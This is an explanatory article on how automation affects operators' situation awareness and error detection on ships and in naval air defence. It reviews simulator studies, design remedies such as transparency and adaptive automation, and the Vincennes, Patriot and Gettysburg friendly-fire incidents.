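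Sixteen students in Berlin, eight European and eight Chinese, sailed a simulated 75-metre coaster through the Isefjord in Denmark. None had a boating licence, so they trained first. Each steered one route with a joystick and let an autopilot steer the other. Half had only easy extra tasks, such as cancelling an alarm, while the rest also had harder ones, such as memorising a four-digit number when a telephone rang. The simulator froze three times on each route for SAGAT questions. At the planned speeds, each route took only about 23 minutes to sail.

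Students' awareness was lower with the autopilot and with harder tasks, and the two effects were additive. The autopilot did not make up for a high workload. Its effect was strongest on projection. It had no significant effect on overall perception or understanding, although students with the autopilot were worse at reporting how many vessels were within half a nautical mile.

Müller-Plath and colleagues interpret this as evidence that the autopilot put people out of the loop. The result for projection is less worrying than it sounds, because its two questions were about the distance to the next waypoint and the change of course there, not about other ships. An operator needs both answers to steer by hand but can manage without them for a while when using an autopilot.

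The vessel count is more relevant to a look-out, but it may also reflect where the students looked. They could find the answer on a tablet that showed the route and marked nearby vessels in red. Students steering by hand had to follow the route on it, so they would have seen the red symbols often. A control question asked about buildings and other structures on the shore, which students could see only by looking out, and they answered it better with the autopilot. They may therefore have moved their attention from the tablet to the view and lost count of the vessels.

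That would still matter on a ship, because an officer who stops checking AIS may miss a vessel hidden by an island. But it would need a different remedy from a general loss of attention, and the experiment cannot distinguish the two. The students also never had to take over from the autopilot, so their lower scores do not show that they would have handled a failure badly. Müller-Plath and colleagues call for a larger test with experienced mariners, although their earlier work found no systematic differences between students and professionals.

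### Do the results carry over to trained crews?

Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning doubt that they do, based on some twenty years of experiments in realistic simulators of complex industrial processes. Their 2018 presentation, *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, lists studies of automation going back to 1997.

Jamieson and Skraaning point out in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* that only four of the 18 experiments in the meta-analysis had any participants who weren't students. The table shows their results as tau, with a dash where the meta-analysis had no figure.

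| Participants | Routine performance | Return to manual | Situation awareness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military personnel without expertise in the task | −.816 | – | 0 |
| Active-duty military personnel | 0 | – | 0 |
| Air traffic controllers | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Airline pilots | 1 | – | – |

None of the three experiments that measured awareness found that more automation had a significant effect on it. Without those three, the average for awareness in the meta-analysis would be about −.40 instead of −.294, so the predicted loss comes entirely from students. Even the benefit to routine performance is inconsistent in this table. Four experiments are too few to show that trained people are unaffected, especially since significance tests can easily miss real effects in small samples, but they do show that the meta-analysis averages are a poor guide to what will happen with a trained crew.

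Jamieson and Skraaning think the idea of levels may itself be at fault. They report that several airlines gave up policies based on fixed levels because pilots combine the parts of an automatic flight system in ways that don't form a single scale. At a 2014 workshop on automating oil drilling, nobody said yes when a speaker asked whether anyone found levels useful.

According to Jamieson and Skraaning, Kaber accepts that results conflict but wants to keep the framework because it is convenient and researchers have nothing better to offer designers. They reply that the more detailed models Kaber calls for would not fix a faulty concept, and would need far more data on human performance than researchers are likely to collect. Convenience is not enough to justify using levels of automation to predict how much an officer will know.

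In their own experiment, reported in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) tested licensed nuclear power plant crews in a full-scope simulator, which reproduces a whole control room. A computer helped the crews carry out procedures at several degrees of automation. The crews' awareness rose as automation increased. Neither performance during failures nor workload changed as the lumberjack effect predicts.

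Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, made five criticisms:

- The failure was in the plant, where a valve would not close. The computer guiding the crew kept working, but the lumberjack effect concerns failures of the automation itself.
- The awareness measure asked which plant readings were important. Crews could answer from general knowledge without knowing what the readings were at the time.
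- The crews' own ratings showed more out-of-the-loop problems at higher degrees of automation, as predicted, but Jamieson and Skraaning gave these little weight.
- There were eight crews in each condition, which may be too few to detect a difference.
- The experiment did not measure routine performance, so it could not compare the benefit with the cost.

The first criticism is decisive for the results on failure, because more guidance could easily help a crew if the computer keeps guiding them correctly while a valve sticks. The second is nearly as strong. A merchant officer may know that a trawler's bearing matters without knowing that it has been steady for six minutes, and only the steady bearing warns of a collision. The experiment therefore does not show that automation improves the kind of awareness a watchkeeper needs.

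The crews' ratings are harder to interpret. Experienced operators may sense a loss of control before it affects their results, so designers should take such ratings seriously. But people can also dislike a system that does them no harm, and these crews performed no worse with this one.

None of these criticisms provides the missing evidence from professionals. Only one of the nine experiments behind the return-to-manual figure tested professionals, who were air traffic controllers, and it found no relation. Wickens and colleagues accept that the question is still open for complex work. Jamieson and Skraaning replied that finding no effect is still informative. They suspect that any effect outside the laboratory is trivially small, but eight crews are too few to establish this.

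In 2024 Skraaning and Jamieson argued that researchers had defined automation failure too narrowly. Experiments usually make one automatic function fail for no apparent reason, but in several airline accidents faulty sensors fed wrong data to automation, which then worked as programmed. Ships face the same problem when one vessel broadcasts a false position over AIS and another vessel's software plots it.

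The effect of more automation on a bridge may therefore depend on what goes wrong. If the trawler suddenly turns, working tracking software can help the officer see the danger sooner. If the software has misclassified the trawler, the 2021 submarine experiment suggests that the officer is less likely to notice the error once the machine has acted on it. That experiment tested students, and nobody has yet shown how large the difference would be for working officers.

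## Which designs help operators notice errors and take over?

When software labels a trawler as a merchant ship, evidence against the label is often visible, such as the trawler's lights or its slow, irregular course. An officer may still overlook this evidence because of complacency or automation bias. A complacent officer checks the software less because it has been right for months, and attends to the radio or another contact instead. In automation bias, the officer relies on the software's answer instead of searching for evidence, and so sees no need to pick up the binoculars after reading "merchant ship" on the screen.

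*Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, which presents a scale for measuring how prone people are to complacency, notes that complacency affects experts as well as novices. Calling an officer complacent requires a standard for how often to check, and there may not be one. An officer who rarely checks a very reliable classifier may be using the time well until the classifier fails.

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh reported the first experimental evidence of automation-induced complacency in 1993. When people had other tasks besides monitoring, after about 20 minutes they were much worse at detecting the automation's failures if its reliability had stayed constant than if it had varied. When monitoring was their only task, they detected failures very efficiently in both cases. Complacency in this experiment therefore depended on having other tasks, which a lone officer on a bridge always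 has.

Operators do not necessarily use the attention that automation frees for useful work. In *Detecting a Single Automation Failure* (Bowden, Griffiths and colleagues, 2023), people did a simulated air traffic control task with or without automation that detected and resolved conflicts between aircraft. With automation, they had a lower workload but felt less engaged and did no better on the tasks they still did by hand.

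### One failure after a long run of success

Many experiments make the automation fail often so that there are enough failures to count. At sea, an officer may go months before the first serious failure. Sibley, Devlin and colleagues came closer to this situation in *Near-Perfect Automation* (2021), in which 73 people monitored three search feeds for 40 minutes while automation did the searching. The automation made only two mistakes, one miss and one false alarm. Only 34% of participants identified the miss, while 67% identified the false alarm.

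Operators are less likely to notice an automated system's misses than its false alarms, because a miss puts nothing on the screen for them to check. In *Detecting Automation Failures in a Simulated Supervisory Control Environment* (Foroughi, Sibley and colleagues, 2019), 96 people monitored displays that were right 70%, 85% or 95% of the time. They overlooked the automation's misses about 2.5 times as often as its false alarms, and they detected fewer failures when their workload was high.

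At the rates in the near-perfect experiment, operators would fail to correct 66% of misses but only 33% of false alarms. Designers therefore have a reason to set alarm thresholds that allow more false alarms than they would accept based on the machine's error rates alone.

People who noticed a failure trusted the automation less afterwards, while those who missed it trusted the automation more because they thought it had worked correctly again. Sibley and colleagues also tracked eye movements and found that people who noticed the false alarm had more complex gaze patterns in the two minutes around it. That period includes the time after they noticed, so the more complex gaze patterns may have been a result of detecting the error as well as a cause.

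A gradual loss of reliability is harder to notice than a single clear failure. Tan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection in Automated Decision Aids*, analysed an experiment in which 60 people inspected phone screens for scratches with a computer's help. The computer was right either 75% or 90% of the time during training. In some later runs, its reliability dropped by 5 or 10 percentage points without warning, and people pressed a button if they thought it had got worse.

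After 100 items, people had a 50% chance of reporting a decline when the computer's accuracy had dropped 4.6 points from 90%, or 2.5 points from 75%. Tan and colleagues conclude that high early reliability makes people slower to suspect a small decline. But their fitted model also gives a typical person a 31% chance of reporting a decline when accuracy had stayed at 75%, compared with 9% when it had stayed at 90%. Some of the apparent sensitivity with the poorer computer was therefore a greater readiness to report a decline. Either way, operators could work through a hundred contacts without suspecting that a sonar classifier had lost a few points of accuracy in new waters.

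The remedies below are ordered from strongest evidence to weakest: transparency, automation that adjusts itself, automation that the operator adjusts, scheduled manual work, and having operators judge before they see the machine's answer. The order reflects how much each has been tested and whether the tests used trained people and tasks resembling a watch. Few of the tests measured whether people caught more of the machine's errors, and even transparency does poorly on that measure.

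### Showing navigators what the software is doing

Transparency means displaying what the machine has detected, how it reached its answer and what it will do next. If the display shows that a planned turn depends on classifying a vessel as a merchant ship, an officer who recognises it as a trawler can see at once that the plan is wrong.

Koen van de Merwe, a researcher working with DNV, designed such displays for software that steers ships to avoid collisions and groundings. Van de Merwe (2023) arranged the information in layers that roughly match the four stages of automation: detected objects, the risk picture, planned actions and the execution of those actions. *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, van de Merwe's thesis, reports that observations and interviews with 11 navigators established what information they needed, and that workshops with five navigators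 refined the screens.

In *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness, Mental Workload*, Van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues tested 34 navigators on 16 traffic situations, some simple and some complex, with four levels of software transparency. More transparency improved the navigators' situation awareness without adding to their workload. Complex traffic generally made awareness worse, but with enough transparency it no longer reduced their understanding of what the software was doing.

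Navigators took longer to understand the software's decisions and planned actions when the display also showed its reasoning. A ship at 12 knots covers about 60 metres in ten seconds, so a short delay matters little with a trawler 5 miles away, but more with a kayak that becomes visible two and a half minutes ahead. Van de Merwe and colleagues advise caution where time is critical.

This experiment on transparency is the most relevant to a merchant bridge because it used real navigators and a real navigational problem. Their task was to interpret what the system showed them, so better scores do not establish that they would notice a wrong classification or take over in time.

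### Transparency and wrong advice

The uncrewed-vehicle experiments by Monica Tatasciore, Shayne Loft and colleagues measured how people handled wrong advice. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024), 131 students each completed 200 missions. In each mission, they had 25 seconds to choose between two vehicles by comparing travel time, fuel consumption and how easily others could detect each one. These factors had different weights, and conditions such as rain could change the figures. A computer recommended one vehicle and was right 75% of the time.

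With low transparency, the students saw how much weight the computer gave each factor. With high transparency, they also saw bar charts showing which conditions it had taken into account and how much each had changed the result. A student could spot an error by noticing that the rain symbol was missing from a chart or that the adjustment for rain was wrong. Some correct recommendations also contained small errors, so students couldn't rely on rejecting the advice whenever they found a mistake.

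High transparency led to faster correct decisions, lower workload and more trust. Students accepted correct advice more often, and their sensitivity (d′ in signal detection theory) improved. But they did not reject wrong advice more often, even though they had all the information they needed to find the computer's mistakes. The extra display mainly made them more willing to agree with the computer.

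Earlier experiments reviewed in the paper had similar results. In one, by Bhaskara and colleagues, people rejected less of the wrong advice when transparency was higher. In another, Gegoff and colleagues told people before each block how reliable the automation would be, and transparency helped them reject wrong advice only in the low-reliability blocks. An explanation seems to help people find an error when they already have reason to look for one, so transparency is a weak protection against the first failure of a machine that has been right for months.

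Letting operators ask for the explanation can save reading time. Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues (2025) tested this in two studies, reported in *Adaptable Automation Transparency*. People chose the fuller display on 41% of missions. They chose it more often when the mission seemed difficult, but no more often when a mistake would have been more serious. Having the choice did not make their decisions more accurate. Always showing the fuller display did not improve accuracy in these two studies either, although it did when the researchers pooled all their studies that used the task.

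Transparency can also add work. In *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation* (Vogl, Atchley and colleagues, 2025), 24 US Army aviators did four tasks at once on a computer that could take over part of the work. In some sessions, a display showed what the automation was doing and why. The pilots' workload was higher with this display, and they understood and anticipated events less well. The results probably differ from those of the other experiments because the navigators and students were reading about a decision they had to judge, while the pilots were reading about a task the automation was doing when they had other tasks to do themselves.

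Vogl and colleagues recommend showing explanations only on demand or in selected phases of a flight. The students did not ask for more information when more was at stake, which casts some doubt on showing explanations on demand. *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human–Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (Zhang, Xu and Guedes Soares, 2025) covers 100 studies on autonomous ships and proposes that the computer should decide what to explain, and when, from estimates of the operator's state. The display would then depend on measuring workload, which has its own problems.

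### Warning that errors are likely

A simpler form of transparency is to state the machine's confidence. About half the students in the 2024 experiment saw with each recommendation whether the computer was "highly" or "somewhat" confident, which they knew meant 90% or 60%. Overall, this group did no better than the others. When confidence was lower, they rejected more of both the wrong and the correct advice, without getting better at telling the two apart. They also took longer and reported more workload.

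Confidence labels probably help little when there are two options and the advice is right 60% of the time. Such advice is still better than its opposite, so a person with no other information should accept it whatever the label. The label helps only if it prompts a check that finds an error. By contrast, in McGuirl and Sarter's experiment on ice forming on aircraft, which *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* also reviews, low-confidence advice was right only 25% of the time. Pilots could gain just by rejecting it, and some reported always doing so.

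Warning operators about conditions that may make the automation less reliable has more direct support. In the air traffic experiment, Bowden and colleagues told people in advance how reliable to expect the automation to be. The automation failed once, by missing a conflict, and more people detected the failure when they expected low reliability at that time than when they expected high reliability. On a submarine, a similar warning might read "classifier untested on this seabed".

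This is the clearest evidence among these remedies that a design can help people notice a first failure, but it comes from one experiment with a simulated task. People may also have relaxed when they expected no trouble, which could explain part of the difference. If so, using warnings could make a failure that comes without one harder to notice. A warning that stays on for most of a watch would also soon mean nothing to operators.

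### Adaptive automation in a Dutch command centre

Adaptive automation gives the machine more of the work when the operator is overloaded or has missed something. It is also meant to give work back when things are quiet, so the operator stays involved. The most detailed naval design comes from Tjerk de Greef and Henryk Arciszewski of the Dutch research organisation TNO.

Their system doesn't have one level for the whole command centre. As de Greef and Arciszewski explain in *Triggering Adaptive Automation in Naval Command and Control*, it sets the level separately for each task on each track. The computer might classify distant merchant ships by itself while the officer classifies an unknown aircraft. The officer and the computer each form their own view of every track, and the system stores both views and compares them. There are four levels:

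| Level | What the computer does | Example: the class of one track |
|---|---|---|
| Advice | Shows its view when the officer asks | The officer presses a key and sees "fishing vessel" |
| Consent | Also alerts the officer when the two views differ | An alert shows that the officer has "merchant ship" and the computer "fishing vessel" |
| Veto | Acts on its own view and alerts the officer, who can intervene | The computer labels the track and displays a message |
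| System | Takes over the task entirely | The computer labels the track |

Two kinds of trigger change the level of automation. A local trigger concerns one track that the officer has missed or put off, such as an aircraft that is still unidentified when it crosses a set distance from the ship. The computer then intervenes for that track only. If that distance were 20 nautical miles, an aircraft flying towards the ship at 480 knots would be two and a half minutes away when the computer intervened.

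A global trigger responds to overload, and is harder to design. An early version used only the time the officer took to respond to the computer's signals. De Greef and Arciszewski (2007), in *A Closed-Loop Adaptive System for Command and Control*, calculated a threshold for one warfare officer from the average response time and its standard error:

32.9 + 3.0 = 35.9 seconds

In one scenario, seven of the 21 responses were slower than the officer's normal range, so a third of all signals would have triggered extra help. An officer who is coping well will often exceed this range because it is based on the standard error, which measures how precisely the average is known, not how much single responses vary. The signals were also unevenly spread, and the computer would have had no way to detect an overload during a gap of more than seven minutes.

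De Greef and Arciszewski combined several indicators. Slower responses and a growing number of differences between the officer's view and the computer's suggest that the officer is falling behind. The number of tracks, and how many of them are unknown, suspect or hostile, indicates how much work there is. In a check with 18 students, rated workload rose as scenarios went from 9 tracks to 19 and then 34. The number of hostile tracks also rose, from 1 to 7 to 16, so the check cannot show which of these two indicators matters more.

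The main trial used four warfare officers and four assistants from the Royal Netherlands Navy. They built a picture of the traffic around a simulated ship and defended the ship in scenarios of about 20 minutes. Two scenarios involved conventional warfare, and two involved smuggling with a possible terrorist attack. *Adaptive Automation Based on an Object-Oriented Task Model* reports that adaptive automation raised efficiency by 60% overall and by 65% in the more complicated scenarios, with no negative side effects. The officers rated their workload and trust about the same with and without adaptive automation.

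This is a large gain with the right kind of users, but eight people is a small sample. All the scenarios were meant to be demanding, so the trial was a poor test of how well the computer returns work to officers when the workload falls. The comparison with a non-adaptive mode does not show whether the officers gained from the timing of the help or simply from having more of it. A permanently higher level of automation would have been a better comparison. Greater efficiency also does not show that an officer would notice a wrong identity on a track the computer had taken over.

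A broader analysis, Jessica Johnson's *Teaming With Technology* (2025), combined 35 studies of adaptive automation and found average improvements, in Hedges' g, of about 0.35 for performance, 0.50 for workload and 0.30 for safety measures such as awareness and recovery from failures. Triggers based on the operator's state did best, and triggers based on performance did worst. But some of the studies compared adaptive automation with manual work rather than with fixed automation, so the averages partly reflect the benefit of having any automation at all. In the submarine track management experiments, however, an aid that switched with the task load improved neither performance nor workload.

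TNO has since applied the idea to uncrewed naval boats. In *Designing by Degree*, van Tuijn, van Dijk and colleagues (2026) showed two domain experts one design in which the operator selects tasks and another in which the operator only sets goals. Neither was better in every situation, so the team combined them and showed the result to two more experts. In the combined design, the computer does most of the observing and interpreting, while the operator has more say over decisions. The opinions of four experts can help improve the design but are too few to test it.

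In their design's "human-approved" mode, the boat carries out a critical action either when the operator approves it (level 5 on the ten-level scale) or when the time for a veto runs out (level 6). The level of automation can easily drift from 5 to 6, because an overloaded operator who does nothing would count as having approved.

### Letting the operator set the level

With adaptable automation, the operator decides when to hand work to the machine and when to take it back. The operator therefore always knows which tasks the machine is doing and isn't surprised by a change. De Greef and Arciszewski object that an operator who needs help is already overloaded and will probably neglect the extra task of asking for it.

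The Army aviators' experiment suggests a way round this objection. A model of the pilot's workload triggered the automation, which took over either with or without the pilot's agreement. When the handover was voluntary, pilots understood the situation much better and spent less time checking a task the automation was doing. The best combination was a voluntary handover without the explanatory display. On a ship's bridge, the software could similarly offer to track the distant ships, and the officer could accept or decline. Answering the offer takes a moment, so this arrangement suits a gradual build-up of traffic better than an emergency.

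Letting operators choose the level of automation has worked less well in other studies. In *Calibrating adaptable automation to individuals* (2019), people looked and listened for targets with one of four levels of automation. Those who were worse at controlling their attention preferred more automation, and people performed better with a preassigned level than with one they chose. In the track management experiments, students who switched the aid on and off themselves performed moderately better than without it but still lost awareness. Operators apparently know whether they want help, but may not know which level will serve them best. Because the results conflict, adaptable automation ranks below adaptive automation, although asking the operator before a handover looks worthwhile in either.

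### Scheduled work by hand

A ship could require its officers to plot and classify by hand for part of each watch. This would keep them in practice and return their attention to the raw evidence, so they might notice when the software has been wrong.

There is surprisingly little evidence for returning tasks to operators at intervals, although it seems an obvious measure. Johnson describes adaptive systems that did this, after which people detected critical changes more reliably than under continuous high automation. None of the 35 studies measured whether people kept their skills over the long term. Two had people work by hand after using the automation. One found no difference between adaptive and fixed automation, and the other found that people performed slightly worse after adaptive automation, which had handled critical parts of the task.

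Manual periods also increase errors when the machine is more accurate than the person. If the software mislabels 2 contacts in 100 and the officer mislabels 10, having the officer classify by hand for ten minutes of every hour raises the overall error rate from 2 to about 3.3 in 100. The ship's crew can avoid most of this increase by keeping the software running in the background and comparing its answers with the officer's, as the Dutch system does. Manual periods are also hard to schedule, because a quiet hour is the safest time to practise but may offer no contacts to classify.

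### Judging before seeing the machine's answer

The last remedy targets automation bias directly by having the operator enter a class before the software shows its own. The software's answer therefore cannot replace the operator's search. This should also make the two less likely to share an error, which makes a second look useful.

None of the experiments described here tested this design on people monitoring contacts, so it comes last. The Dutch system is the nearest working example, because the officer and the computer make separate assessments and the computer flags the differences. But the officer can see the computer's assessment by pressing a key, and a busy officer could copy it.

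Frequent disagreements may also lead officers to accept the software's answer automatically, which would bring back the original problem. With the error rates above, and independent errors, 100 contacts would produce about 12 disagreements, and the software would be right in about ten of them and the officer in about two. It would help to settle each disagreement with new evidence, such as a closer look at the lights or a different sonar frequency, instead of asking the officer to choose between the two answers.

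If the officer judges every contact before seeing the software's answer, the software saves no classification work. The software could instead hide its answer for a random one in ten contacts until the officer has judged them. That would take a tenth of the time needed to judge every contact and show whether the officer and the software tend to make the same mistakes, but it would expose at most about a tenth of the software's errors. The officer would still need to judge every contact that could endanger the ship.

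## How have navies divided the work, and what went wrong?

An officer needs time to judge every contact before seeing the software's answer. An air-defence crew may have less than five minutes between learning of a possible threat and the last moment to fire, so armed forces gave machines a large share of this work decades ago. US forces using two of these systems, Aegis at sea and Patriot on land, have since shot down an airliner and three American or allied aircraft by mistake.

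### What Aegis and Patriot leave to their crews

US cruisers and destroyers use Aegis to defend themselves and nearby ships against aircraft and missiles. Its radar detects contacts at long range. Its computers track many of them at once, send the tracks to other ships and combine data from several sensors on the displays. People had to identify the type of aircraft being tracked. According to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to do this.

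The crew worked from the aircraft's behaviour and from identification friend or foe (IFF), a radio system that sends a coded signal to an aircraft and receives a coded reply. Only military aircraft reply in Mode II, while civilian and military aircraft both use Mode III. In the ship's combat information centre, an identification supervisor labelled the tracks, a tactical information coordinator reported changes, and an air-warfare adviser assessed the threat for the captain, who decided whether to fire.

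On Aegis ships, acquiring information was highly automated, while people did much of the analysis and made the decisions. A crew can change this division by entering rules in advance, called doctrine, under which Aegis labels or engages tracks without waiting for an order. The level of automation therefore depends on which rules are switched on, but in both Aegis shootdowns described here, the captain decided to fire.

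Patriot is a land-based missile system whose computer also classifies what the radar tracks. A psychologist who first worked with it in the late 1970s, writing for the think tank CNAS (2017), describes two operating modes. In semi-automatic mode, an operator has to order each launch. In automatic mode, Patriot launches at whatever it classifies as a threat unless an operator stops it. A US directive on autonomous weapons now regulates this kind of operation. The two modes correspond roughly to levels 5 and 6 on the ten-level scale, and in both the operator starts from the computer's classification.

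The wrong identity arose differently in each of the failures:

| Case | What the machine showed | What the crew believed | Stage that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| USS *Vincennes*, 1988 | An aircraft climbing | A fighter descending to attack | Analysis, by people |
| Patriot, 2003 | Attacking missiles | Attacking missiles | Analysis, by the machine |
| USS *Gettysburg*, 2024 | Unknown contacts | Incoming cruise missiles | Acquisition, by the machine, then analysis, by people |

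### USS Vincennes and Iran Air Flight 655

On 3 July 1988, the cruiser *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when an Iran Air Airbus took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield shared by civilian and military aircraft. Seven minutes and five seconds after the ship first detected the airliner, the captain decided to fire. Two missiles destroyed the plane and killed all 290 people on board.

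The first mistake involved the IFF equipment, which the identification supervisor set to accept replies from the distance of Bandar Abbas, where the contact had appeared. This setting, called a range gate, did not follow the aircraft towards the ship, and the supervisor would have had to move it by hand. The equipment then registered a Mode II reply with a code that US intelligence associated with Iranian F-14 fighters. The airliner was not transmitting in Mode II. The reply probably came from a military aircraft on the ground, with atmospheric conditions carrying its signal unusually far.

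The ship's main radar system held only a Mode III reply for the contact, and the Mode II reply never reappeared. But the supervisor had announced an F-14, and the crew had entered that label into the system. One officer suggested that the contact might be a commercial aircraft. Nobody else in the combat information centre disputed the label, and anyone who looked at the track afterwards saw "F-14" but not how weak the evidence for it was.

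The second mistake is harder to explain. The ship's data tapes show that the airliner climbed steadily, but in the last half minute or so before the decision to fire, the tactical information coordinator reported that it was descending. The coordinator's own console would have shown the altitude increasing. The air-warfare adviser had the same readout but passed the report to the captain without checking it, later explaining, "I had no reason to doubt them."

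Three other members of the watch also believed that the aircraft was descending, but the investigators could not establish that they had done so independently. If all four relied on the same shouted report, their agreement is little better as evidence than one person's belief. Medical specialists who joined the investigation suggested "scenario fulfillment" as an explanation, in which people who are sure that an attack is coming misperceive data that do not fit. This is nearly the reverse of automation bias, because the crew believed one another when the machine was right.

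The displays made the mistake easier to make. Four screens, each 42 inches square, showed the captain and senior officers the position, course and speed of every track, but could not show altitude in real time. The captain was following the gunboats on the large screen and relied on spoken reports for information about aircraft. The aircraft was closing at five to six miles a minute, so when the captain decided to fire, at a range of about nine miles, it was less than two minutes away. Long-range radar normally gives a crew more time, but not when an aircraft takes off from a nearby airfield.

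Two senior officers who reviewed the findings disagreed about how much the mistakes mattered. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought the captain would probably have fired anyway. He reasoned that the contact would have remained "unidentified assumed hostile" without the F-14 label, that an attacker can transmit a civilian code, and that even an aircraft above 13,000 feet could have attacked the ship. General George Crist, who headed US Central Command, thought the report of a rapid descent "may have been pivotal".

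Crist is more convincing about the altitude. A steady climb was one of the few signs of an airliner still available in the last minute, and Crowe personally recommended looking for a way to show on the large screens whether a contact was ascending or descending. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*, Crowe at first told the public after the engagement that the aircraft had been diving and outside its normal air corridor. The investigation found that it was climbing and inside the corridor.

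### Patriot in Iraq

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three people. The Defense Science Board (2005) found that Patriot had misclassified friendly aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, and as a tactical ballistic missile.

The encrypted IFF mode might have exposed the error, but it performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises, so the lack of a friendly reply was weak evidence that an aircraft was hostile. Links between air-defence systems might also have exposed it, but they were weak, and a battery could be "very much alone", without tracks from other radars to compare with its own.

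The operators were poorly prepared to reject the label. The board said that the system operated largely automatically and that crews were trained to trust the software, an approach that suits a heavy missile attack. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) quotes an Army briefing that said Patriot officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years, and that some of the skills they needed to follow other air traffic had weakened. The board's full report is classified and its public summary does not reconstruct each crew's decision, so it is unclear how closely the operators examined the classifications before the launches.

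Patriot did well at the job it had been sent to do. It engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened its defended areas, and the board counted eight successes and one probable success. But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties over the same 30 days. Two shootdowns in 41,000 sorties is about one in 20,000. As a share of what Patriot fired at, the result is far worse:

2 friendly aircraft ÷ (9 missiles + 2 friendly aircraft) = 18%

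The U.S. Army Research Laboratory gives the same figure and calls it unacceptable. The arithmetic is similar to that of rare mines on a seabed. Each sortie could pass several of the roughly 60 batteries, and the board estimated that batteries had millions of chances to observe a friendly aircraft. With two million such chances, one fatal error per million is enough to produce two shootdowns.

The board recommended giving operators more oversight and control by changing software, displays and training. This would help only if operators had evidence that did not come from the same classifier. An operator who sees one track, one label and no IFF reply has little reason to overrule the machine, whatever the operating mode. The board also recommended repairing IFF and setting up safe return corridors for aircraft. A contact flying along such a corridor is probably friendly even if its transponder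 is broken, so the corridor gives the operator a separate reason to doubt the label.

### USS Gettysburg and the returning jets

Early on 22 December 2024, the cruiser *Gettysburg* fired two missiles at US Navy F/A-18s returning to the aircraft carrier *Harry S. Truman* in the Red Sea. The crew of one jet ejected before a missile hit it. The other missile passed within about 100 feet of the second jet, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025). Both jets had appeared as "unknown" on the cruiser's screens, and the cruiser's crew mistook them for anti-ship cruise missiles.

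The mistake was easier to make that night because the Houthi movement in Yemen had been firing drones and cruise missiles at the ships. Several sources of information had also failed or were limited:

- **IFF:** Replies from aircraft were sometimes out of date or missing from the display. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* quotes the investigation's list of intermittent faults.
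- **Link 16:** This data network, through which aircraft report their position and identity, had failed for about three hours that evening, as Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) describes.
- **Radar:** The cruiser reduced its radar coverage while its helicopter landed, and an airborne radar aircraft overhead had a fault of its own.

The watch in the combat information centre changed while the jets were returning. The Washington Times (2025) reports that the new operators did not know about the IFF fault. According to Air Force Times, people on the cruiser also believed that all friendly aircraft had landed.

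The operators therefore misunderstood what "unknown" meant. Suppose, using invented numbers, that nine friendly jets and one missile are approaching. If IFF is working and 99% of friendly aircraft reply, an average of 0.09 jets will show as unknown alongside the missile, and an unknown contact will be a missile about 92% of the time. If faults block half the replies, about 4.5 jets will show as unknown, and the figure falls to about 18%. The screen shows the same label in both cases, so the watch team needs to know the condition of a sensor as well as its output.

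Aegis has a safeguard against this kind of mistake. Kevin Eyer, a retired captain who commanded three Aegis cruisers, explains in Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown* that the system automatically sends an encrypted IFF query before any launch and blocks the missile only if it receives a valid reply. Eyer thinks the ship's software had delayed three kinds of message: IFF replies, position reports from Link 16, and reports from the operators who analyse radar emissions. One of those operators had apparently recognised the jet from its radar, but reported this by pressing a button instead of speaking.

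Eyer wrote before the Navy published its findings and inferred part of this account. The official list of IFF faults supports some of it but does not confirm that all three kinds of message were held up. If they were, three apparently separate checks depended on one piece of software, and an analyst using the RBAT method could not have counted them as three independent safeguards.

People could still have prevented the shootdown. The Washington Times quotes the report as saying that "multiple data points" should have shown that the aircraft were friendly. The War Zone reports that calls to cease fire went unheard or were ignored. Air Force Times reports that after the radio message "Stop shooting at us", the officer overseeing the battle for the strike group gave no order to stop for almost five minutes. The investigators concluded that the captain had low situation awareness, that the team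 could not help restore it, and that the decision to fire was neither reasonable nor prudent.

The summary in U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) lists too little joint training, a lack of forceful backup on the cruiser and poor cohesion across the group, but no equipment faults. Good evidence supports the training problem, since the cruiser had operated with the group on only seven of the previous 45 days, and the Navy had cut a planned ten-day joint exercise to two days.

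The Aviationist states that no mechanical failure contributed, but the same article lists the IFF and airborne radar faults among the reasons the jets appeared as unknown. Senior officers told The War Zone and other reporters that the IFF problem affected more ships than *Gettysburg*, and that the Navy had since spent over $55 million correcting deficiencies in Aegis. The equipment faults explain why the machine failed to label the jets as friendly, but not why the crew then labeled them as missiles.

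### Different errors need different checks

A rule to believe the display over other people would probably have helped the crew of *Vincennes*, whose altitude readout was correct, but it would have made no difference to the Patriot crews, whose display was wrong. More scepticism about machines might have saved the aircraft over Iraq, but it would have given the *Vincennes* crew another reason to ignore the readout. Advice to trust automation more, or to trust it less, is therefore poor unless it specifies which output operators should trust.

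It would be more useful to require one check that does not share the suspected error before an irreversible step. On *Vincennes*, the adviser could have read the altitude on the nearest console. The investigators estimated that 20 to 30 seconds passed between the first report of a descent and the decision to fire, which is enough time to read the altitude and correct the captain. A Patriot crew needed a track from another radar, or a return corridor for friendly aircraft. The *Gettysburg* crew needed to ask the carrier whether its jets were still in the air, and to be warned that missing IFF replies did not prove an aircraft was hostile.

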